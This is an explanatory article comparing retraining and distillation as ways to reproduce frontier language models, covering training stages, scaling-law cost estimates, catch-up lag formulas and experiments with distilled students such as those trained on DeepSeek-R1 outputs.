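# Reproducing a frontier AI model: retraining versus distillation, and how long it takes

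## What reproducing a model means, and the two ways to do it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its abilities depend on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Most companies that build frontier models keep the weights private and sell access through an app or an API (an interface that other software can call). Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

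Reproducing a closed model means matching its capability without having its weights. One way is re-pretraining, in which a developer runs the whole training process again on public, licensed or synthetic data, without relying on the target model's outputs. The other is distillation, in which the developer trains a model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Followers have often caught up with a new frontier model within months, and researchers disagree about how much of that speed comes from distillation and how much from the followers' own training.

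### How a language model is made

Training runs in phases, and each phase starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining phase of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this phase the model only predicts the next token of text from the web, academic PDFs and similar sources. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions.

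Mid-training comes next and is much shorter, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, with more of the mixture devoted to mathematics, code and question answering. Training on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents then increases the amount of text the model can handle at once. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term mid-training reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. It is still loosely defined, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase, usually with more specialised data than pretraining. *OctoThinker* includes the use of large-scale synthetic data among the purposes of mid-training, so a reproduction can train on a teacher's text before any stage that people would call fine-tuning.

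Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers, token by token, just as in pretraining but on far less text. Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The last step was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This step has become more important. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the recipes from InstructGPT in 2022, which relied on human demonstrations and comparisons, to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which centred on large-scale reinforcement learning. In several 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models for mathematics, code and other domains, then merge them into one.

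Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. The base model took roughly 47 days and post-training nine, so a developer who already has a good base model can redo the later stages in a fraction of the total time. Olmo 3 Think is small by frontier standards, and Ettinger and colleagues say that the 56 days mostly reflect applying a recipe they already had, so the figure leaves out the research behind the recipe.

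### What an outsider can see of a closed model

A paying customer sends text and gets text back. Current frontier models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which would be the most useful part for anyone hoping to imitate them, but the companies withhold it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they have to request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describe hidden reasoning with an optional summary, and Google gives customers the reasoning itself only in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts the reasoning to protect against distillation.

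At every step, a model also computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. These probabilities carry much more information than the one token it outputs. OpenAI's API can return some of them, but not while a model is reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Customers can turn reasoning off in the smaller GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in that family. So for the models most worth copying, an outsider has only text and perhaps a summary.

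### Two meanings of distillation

The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, and there it meant something that needs those probabilities. The student trains to match the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens. Write $q$ for the teacher's distribution and $p_\theta$ for the student's, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. Leaving out a smoothing factor, the quantity to minimise over a text $x$, as given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is

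$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the positions in the text and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when they agree.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher assigns 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". A student trained on these probabilities gets all of this information, including that "Sydney" is a much more reasonable mistake than "banana", whereas a student trained only on the text gets the word "Canberra". The target distribution then puts all its probability on that token, and the loss at that position becomes $-\log p_\theta(\text{Canberra})$, the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. Black-box distillation, which uses the teacher's text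 but not its weights or token probabilities, is therefore in its basic form fine-tuning on text that another model wrote.

With unlimited samples, training on the teacher's text alone aims at the same student as training on the teacher's full token probabilities, though each token carries less information. This follows from the identity $H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)$, which Lambert goes through in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. Fine-tuning on the teacher's samples minimises, on average, the cross-entropy on the left side. Because $H(q)$ depends only on the teacher, minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence. This holds only if the samples are complete. If the provider strips out the reasoning, the student trains on answers without the steps that produced them, and more samples of the same kind do not supply the missing steps.

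Lambert notes a drawback of matching the teacher's probabilities token by token: the teacher and student must share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. This is part of why the method works best within one company's family of models.

In the black-box setting, the developer has only the teacher's text to train the student on, but can use it in different ways. In the experiments in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), the students got 4,000 prompts with the teacher's responses, but no weights, internal states or training data. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses only text, but its student writes its own answers. A second network learns to distinguish those answers from the teacher's, and its output serves as the student's reward.

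Some writers object to the wider sense of "distillation." *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API and that "synthetic data" would describe today's practice better. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, calls the wider sense inaccurate. The wider sense has prevailed anyway, and the two are easy to confuse. *Keeping up with the GPTs* classifies the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 as distillation in the technical sense, whereas Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes them as the product of plain fine-tuning on R1's text.

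Synthetic data is a broader category that covers any training text a model wrote or rewrote. It includes a teacher's answers, but also web pages that a model rephrased and exercises that a developer's own earlier model composed. The important distinction is whose model wrote the text. The Hugging Face overview lists Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose makers distilled from their own larger or more specialised models, so the word "distillation" in a technical report is not evidence that anyone copied a rival.

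"Re-pretraining" is a nonstandard term for what most writers call "training from scratch". Strictly, though, "training from scratch" means only that the network starts with random weights, so it would also cover a model trained solely on a rival's outputs, which re-pretraining excludes. Epoch AI separates replicating a frontier company's innovations from training on its model's outputs. A developer who works out a rival's method from papers, gossip or new hires, and then runs it on other data, is still re-pretraining.

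### How the routes mix

Few developers use only one route. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an attempt to use only retraining. The company pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-written text, with no synthetic data, and tried to filter out any AI-written text it had collected. After another 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, the model learned to reason by reinforcement learning, with no earlier exposure to reasoning traces.

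The filtering was necessary because public web data now includes AI-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimates are based on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrected for the error rates of AI detectors. DeepSeek encountered this problem earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's base model was trained on plain web pages and e-books with no synthetic data added, but that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have picked up knowledge indirectly.

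That is a weak form of exposure. The 24% is a share of pages, regardless of how much of each page a model wrote, and it includes text from every model in use as well as human drafts that a model only polished. The figure is 11.6% on the best-connected sites. A developer who trains on a recent crawl gets a mix of many models' prose, mostly about everyday matters, which is very different from a targeted set of one teacher model's solutions to hard problems.

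Developers who deliberately use a teacher model mostly do so later in training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert places this use in fine-tuning and mid-training, where it seeds reasoning behaviour, and says that a great deal of work remains afterwards, including extensive reinforcement learning. The follower has to do the reinforcement learning itself, because the method improves a model through that model's own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that text from frontier models gives reasoning a good cold start, sometimes as early as the middle of pretraining, but is far from the main driver of Chinese companies' progress. Both sources offer expert judgement without measurements to support it.

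Some arrangements can't be clearly classified as retraining or distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce data for a small tool that converts PDFs into clean text, runs the tool over a large archive, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. The newsletter leaves open whether the new model is distilled from GPT, and the usual definitions don't settle it. It is more useful to ask how much of the training signal came from a teacher model, and at which stage.

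| Role of the teacher | What happens in training | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human-written text, AI text filtered out, own reinforcement learning | MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft AI |
| Accidental | Ordinary web pages happen to contain model-written answers | DeepSeek's base model | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Tool | A teacher helps build software that cleans or converts the data | PDF converters | Interconnects |
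| Starter | Model-written reasoning in mid-training and fine-tuning, then own reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 Think | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Whole of post-training | An existing base model, fine-tuned on the teacher's text | Small Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1 | Hugging Face |
| Throughout | The student trains alongside a larger model and sees as much data | Some Llama 4 models | Epoch AI |

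The bottom row is hard to achieve with only external access to a frontier model. Epoch AI doubts that a developer could do it that way, and Meta owned both the teacher and student models when it made Llama 4.

### Capability, imitation and theft

A follower has reproduced a capability when its model does the same tasks about as well, even if the two models differ in style and fail on different questions. Imitating a model is a different goal, tested by whether the student gives the answers the teacher would give. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability* tests its students this way, comparing their responses with the teacher's on prompts kept out of training. Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other, since a student can pick up a teacher's tone and layout and still fail at the mathematics the teacher can do.

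Stealing the weights differs from both retraining and distillation because the thief gets the model itself, at full strength from the first day. The thief also gets its token probabilities and its unedited reasoning. Distillation through an API provides none of these.

### The lag and its clock

The lag between a leader and a follower can be defined in two ways, which can give different numbers on the same day. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level. If $F(t)$ is the frontier's capability at time $t$ and $G(t)$ is the follower's, the backward-looking lag is the $b$ that solves $F(t-b) = G(t)$, and the forward-looking lag is the $f$ that solves $G(t+f) = F(t)$.

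Suppose the frontier scores 100 in January and 110 in July, and the follower reaches 100 in July. The follower's backward-looking lag in July is six months. If it then takes until the following March to reach 110, its forward-looking lag in July was eight months, though nobody could have known that at the time. The two lags are equal when the frontier and the follower improve in parallel. When the follower is falling further behind, the backward-looking lag is shorter.

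Either way, the measured time depends on whether the frontier "reached" a level when a company finished a model internally, announced it, or opened it to customers. These dates are sometimes far apart. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement of o1, OpenAI's first such model. It adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the gap could be months if counted from when o1 was finished.

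When to start the clock depends on the route. Counting from the date a model is completed internally measures a lead most accurately, but outsiders seldom know that date. An announcement alone can help a follower who is re-pretraining, because it shows that such a model can be built. Distillation cannot begin until the follower has access to the teacher. Lambert uses similar reasoning to conclude that Anthropic's Fable 5 arrived too late to have been a teacher for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. If a company never releases a model, the distillation clock for that model never starts.

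Reproduction time is usually counted until the follower releases a model that matches the original on a chosen set of tests, so it comes out shorter with a narrow set than with a broad one. The follower also waits between finishing its model and releasing it, so counting from release to release is fair only if both developers wait about equally long.

Training time gives a rough check on any such figure. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes about three months. If so, a developer that matches a new model four weeks after its release must have started training its own base model before that release, and could have used the new model's outputs only in the later stages of training.

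## What theory predicts about the cost and time of each route

### The compute for a new training run

A follower that trains its own model from the start has to pay for the whole run, and a simple formula gives the approximate cost. When a model reads one token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the token it then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as reading. A model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens therefore takes about

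$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, $N$ counts only those weights. Training a 32-billion-parameter model such as Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens takes about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, almost a hundred times as much, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

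A scaling law predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of data. Researchers fit the law to many smaller runs and extrapolate. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write it as

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token. $E$ is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable, and the other letters are constants that the fit supplies. For any compute budget there is a best split between size and data. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, which turns the cost formula into $C \approx 120N^2$. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower could then train a model about 3.2 times smaller on 3.2 times less text. Many developers go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter,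 because a small model that has trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. In the Olmo 3 example the ratio is about 184.

### How fast the requirement falls

A scaling law holds for one combination of architecture, data and training method. Developers keep improving all three, so reaching a fixed level of capability takes less compute every year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $a$ each year, then $a = 3$ means that the same capability will take a third of the compute a year from now.

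*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most cited estimate. It analyzed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

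Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a single capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. They assumed that the score $S$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

$$S = k \ln F + b$$

Better methods raise $b$. The slope $k$ averaged 0.168 in comparisons of different-sized models within three Llama families, since models in one family share a recipe. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. This estimate is weak because it depends heavily on the slope, ranging from 1× to 50× a year depending on which Llama family is used. The calculation excludes distilled models, so its result is a suitable value of $a$ for a follower that relies on its own training.

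Other estimates fall on both sides of 6×. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10× when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. A pooled estimate in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is only 2.5×, but half its weight comes from the cost of running models rather than training them.

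The highest figures measure something slightly different. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach a given score. It finds that this minimum fell by 16× or 60× a year in 2023–2025, depending on how one averages across score levels. This is the rate that matters most to a follower, but it already includes whatever later models gained from distillation and synthetic data. The estimate is also fragile, since the rates at individual score levels run from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. In the discussion under the post, a critic argued that this wide spread shows the method to be unreliable, and that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. The post's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

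A follower with little compute may also see slower progress than a leader. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations helped equally at every scale, and together they cut the compute needed by less than 10×. But moving from LSTMs, an older network design, to the Transformer behind today's language models cut it by 7.9× at a modest target loss and 29× at a more demanding one. By the researchers' extrapolation, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest models they trained had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude of compute. Leaders and followers both use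 Transformers now, so the finding matters mainly if the next big innovation also favours large runs.

### What the student learns from each token

Distillation replaces some of that compute with information from a finished model. How much information depends on what the student gets to see. Let $q$ and $p_\theta$ again be the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and let $y$ be the token the teacher actually wrote. The student can then minimise any of these losses:

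$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\ln p_\theta(y)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v q(v) \ln \frac{q(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v p_\theta(v) \ln \frac{p_\theta(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The text loss belongs to black-box distillation, and the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence to distillation in the original sense. The reverse divergence swaps the two distributions. The student then usually writes the text itself, and the teacher supplies probabilities for what the student wrote.

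The forward and reverse divergences penalise different mistakes. Suppose the teacher gives 50% each to two good ways of starting a proof, and the student gives 99% to the first and 1% to the second. The forward divergence is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for the second start falls towards zero. The reverse divergence is 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.69 in this example. Forward training therefore pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might do, while reverse training lets a small student settle on one good approach and mainly penalises it for writing things the teacher would not.

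In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Sydney" a 6% chance of following "The capital of Australia is". A student trained only on text would need to see about 560 continuations of that phrase to estimate this probability with a standard error of one percentage point. Real training text almost never repeats a context that often, so the student has to estimate the probabilities from many similar contexts, which takes more tokens.

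### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues measured what the probabilities are worth in pretraining. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, with the students learning purely from the teachers' probabilities, and fitted a scaling law for the result:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

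$L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of data. $N_S$ and $D_S$ are the student's parameter count and number of training tokens. The last bracket has the same form as in the ordinary law, so a bigger student with more data gets closer to its teacher. The bracket before it describes how well the student can follow the teacher, given the strength of each. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through $L_T$. The fitted law predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

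Distillation is cheaper than ordinary training only if two conditions hold. First, the student's compute or data must stay below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training does at least as well. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses that justify its cost. A developer that would have to train a teacher for only one student should train the student directly. A follower that distills a rival's model meets the second condition because the rival has already paid to train the teacher.

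Distillation also requires compute to run the teacher. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, running a 70-billion-parameter teacher on 100 billion tokens takes $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, more than three times the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter student on them. An outside follower pays for this through API fees.

A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. In all of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student's predictions diverged further from the teacher's as the teacher improved. Up to a point, the better training signal outweighs this divergence, but past that point the student's loss rises. The turning point depends on the ratio $L_T/\tilde L_S$, which reflects how well each model learns, not just its size. The practical advice is to choose a teacher to suit the student, with stronger teachers for larger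 students.

These results may not transfer directly to a follower copying a frontier model. The capacity gap is a bigger problem for someone distilling a frontier model into one that fits on a laptop than for a company whose student is nearly as large as the teacher. The threshold matters more for the company, since its budget may be big enough for ordinary training to catch up with distillation. The experiments also don't cover text-only distillation or long reasoning. A worked solution to a hard problem may help a student more than other text of the same length, because the open web contains so few such solutions.

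Distillation is mostly a way to catch up with existing models. Epoch AI notes that it lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but does not produce capabilities beyond those of any existing model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the original training compute. However, some student models in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments ended with a lower loss than their teachers, and reinforcement learning can improve a student further.

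### A follower with a tenth of the compute

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from April 2026, Epoch AI asks whether better efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch argues that efficiency gains can make up for the shortage only if they help the follower more than the leader.

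Epoch AI concludes that leaders probably have an advantage over followers in inventing better methods. Testing ideas takes compute, which leaders have more of, and most of the compute that AI developers buy goes on experiments. Leaders also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Scarcity does push small developers towards efficient designs, though, and DeepSeek has come up with several.

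Copying the leader's methods is easier than inventing new ones, but leaders also get ideas from their smaller rivals' papers. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if copying were enough.

Only training on the leader's outputs clearly helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI admits that its evidence for the size of this effect is thin. Models trained on outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached their science scores with several times less pretraining compute than other models needed, and their mathematics scores with orders of magnitude less. Such a large difference between the two tests suggests that part of the saving is specific to the test. On a wider range of benchmarks, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer tokens. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound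 on the saving from distillation, because distillation was only one part of the training recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and they perform somewhat worse.

One of these savings is measured in compute, another in tokens and a third in parameters, and there is no good way to convert between them. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The evidence supports little more than that, but the guess is enough to estimate how much time distillation might save.

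### How long catching up takes

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance over time. There is also a performance effect, in which every developer, including the leader, gets better performance from the same budget. A follower can therefore reach last year's frontier on a predictable schedule and still be behind the leader.

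The access effect leads to a simple formula. Suppose the leader's new model took $R$ times as much compute as the follower can put into a run today. Training on the leader's outputs cuts the requirement by a factor $d$. Each year better methods cut it by a further factor $a$, while the follower's compute grows by a factor $g$. The follower draws level with that model after $t$ years, when

$$g^t = \frac{R}{d\,a^t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\ln(R/d)}{\ln(a g)}$$

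The forward-looking lag is $t = \ln(R/d)/\ln(ag)$. For a tenfold gap ($R = 10$) and $a = g = 3$, the lag without distillation ($d = 1$) is $\ln 10/\ln 9 = 1.05$ years, or 12.6 months. If distillation saves a factor of three ($d = 3$), the lag drops to 6.6 months. Distillation shortens the lag by $\ln d/\ln(ag)$, which is six months here and doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

The values in this example are illustrative, and better-sourced figures exist for some of them. For $g$, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates the product $ag$ directly, at 10× a year. The table keeps $R = 10$ throughout.

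| Assumptions | $ag$ | Months if $d=1$ | Months if $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: $a=3$, $g=3$ | 9 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| $a=3$, compute grows like chip sales | 7.5 | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| Combined growth from *From AGI to ASI* | 10 | 12.0 | 6.3 |
| $a=6$, compute grows like frontier runs | 30 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| $a=10$, compute grows like frontier runs | 50 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

MIRI's expected rate of 20× already includes the gains from distillation, so it applies only when $d = 1$; dividing by $d$ would count those gains twice. With $g = 5$, this rate gives six months.

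All of these predicted lags are a matter of months, as are the lags that researchers have observed. This agreement is mild support for the formula, but it does not show how much distillation contributes. A follower with $a = g = 3$ and threefold help from distillation waits 6.6 months, and so does a follower that takes nothing from the leader but has $a = 13$, which is well within Epoch AI's interval, and $g = 5$. Telling the two cases apart would require a far more precise estimate of $a$ than anyone has.

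The remaining inputs are uncertain too. The tenfold gap is in total spending on compute, and the gap between two particular training runs can be quite different. No source here gives $g$ for followers. Chinese developers face export controls on chips, so their $g$ may be lower than the leader's. If it is, $R$ is larger at each new release and the lag lengthens.

The formula also assumes that both developers start out equally efficient. Mertens and colleagues found that, with small models, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. At the frontier such differences mattered much less, and compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. In the formula, a follower three times as efficient as the leader gets the same head start as one with $d = 3$. This efficiency advantage may overlap with $d$, since Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources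 of a developer's advantage.

The value of $a$ can also differ between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores that open-weight models typically reach after post-training, for a given amount of pretraining compute. The attainable score kept rising over time in mathematics, but it hardly moved on four of six benchmarks, which test knowledge and some kinds of reasoning. In the extreme case of $a = 1$, only more compute helps, and the wait would be 17 months even with $g = 5$ and no distillation. That case is probably too pessimistic, because the paper mainly compares one quarter with the next. Progress of 3× a year reduces the compute requirement by a factor of only 1.3 in a quarter, which would be easy to miss.

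### The floor

If distillation saved the full tenfold, the formula would give a wait of zero. No developer can release a model that fast, because preparing data, training and post-training all take time, however much compute is available. If data preparation takes a month, training takes the three months that Epoch AI assumes, and post-training takes another month, then retraining takes at least five months from the decision to start, which is longer than two of the entries in the table.

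The follower waits for $t$, the time to close the compute gap, or for this floor, the time to do the work, whichever is longer. The two are not added together, because the trends already include runs of normal length if $a$ and $g$ come from models ordered by release date, as in Ho and colleagues' calculation.

Distillation reduces both the minimum time and the cost, provided the follower already has a strong base model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek distilled R1 using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text once takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly 1,500 times less than pretraining a model of that size on 5.9 trillion tokens. Collecting the examples may well take longer than training on them. The follower's own reinforcement learning takes additional time and is harder to speed up, because the model has to generate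 attempts and have them checked before it can learn from them.

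## Experiments with students trained on a stronger model's outputs

### Imitating ChatGPT

How much a follower saves by training on a leader's outputs depends on what a student model can learn from them. The early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

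Benchmark scores hardly changed, and some fell. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before the fine-tuning and 15% after it, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Scores improved with a larger base model but not with more conversations. The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The students also learned to decline to write toxic text, as ChatGPT does. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

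In a more successful arm of the same experiments, the researchers prompted ChatGPT to write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%, closing almost two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. So the students could learn an ability that their training data covered densely. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous and varied set of its outputs or a better base model, though they allowed that better ways of choosing the data might change the result.

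Snell (2026), one of the study's authors, still argues in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* that broad improvement requires more pretraining, but also tested narrow tasks by fine-tuning partly trained models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on particular benchmarks. Fine-tuning allowed weaker models to score above chance, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models did so.

### What reasoning traces changed

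ChatGPT conversations from 2023 contained conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 writes out its attempts, checks and corrections before it answers, and R1's weights are open, so anyone can train a student on all of that text. DeepSeek trained six open Qwen and Llama models this way, using 800,000 samples and no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the scores below, in percent.

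| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
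| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

AIME is an American math competition for strong high-school students, with 30 problems in the 2024 set. MATH-500 has 500 easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The smallest student model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far below it on GPQA.

The 32-billion-parameter student shows the same unevenness. Alibaba's ordinary chat version of that model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores 26.7% on AIME and 49.0% on GPQA. The student closed 86% of the gap between this chat model and R1 on AIME but only 58% on GPQA, probably because GPQA requires more factual knowledge, which a student cannot get from worked solutions to other problems. Factors other than the student's size also matter, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better on AIME than a Qwen model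 a fifth as large.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning instead of a teacher's outputs. After more than 10,000 training steps, it reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled student. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of the same size, trained on only 920 of R1's solutions to past AIME problems, consistently beat open models trained with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems.

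These comparisons slightly overstate the advantage of distillation because they leave out the cost of making R1. They also use models of modest size. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning without a teacher gave no meaningful improvement on AIME in its early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but large gains in models of 32 billion and up. A follower with a frontier-sized base model may therefore need a teacher less than these students did.

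Outside mathematics and logic, the benefit was small. According to *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025), training on R1's data improved logical reasoning by 9.5% in the Qwen models and 19.9% in the Llama models, but overall performance by only 1.6% and 2.7%. Several students got worse at understanding text, extracting information or writing. On the same tests, QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model, scored 2.6% higher than R1's student of the same size. This is weak evidence that a developer's own post-training can match distillation at this scale, though it is unclear how much text from other models went into QwQ-32B.

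### How many examples a student needs

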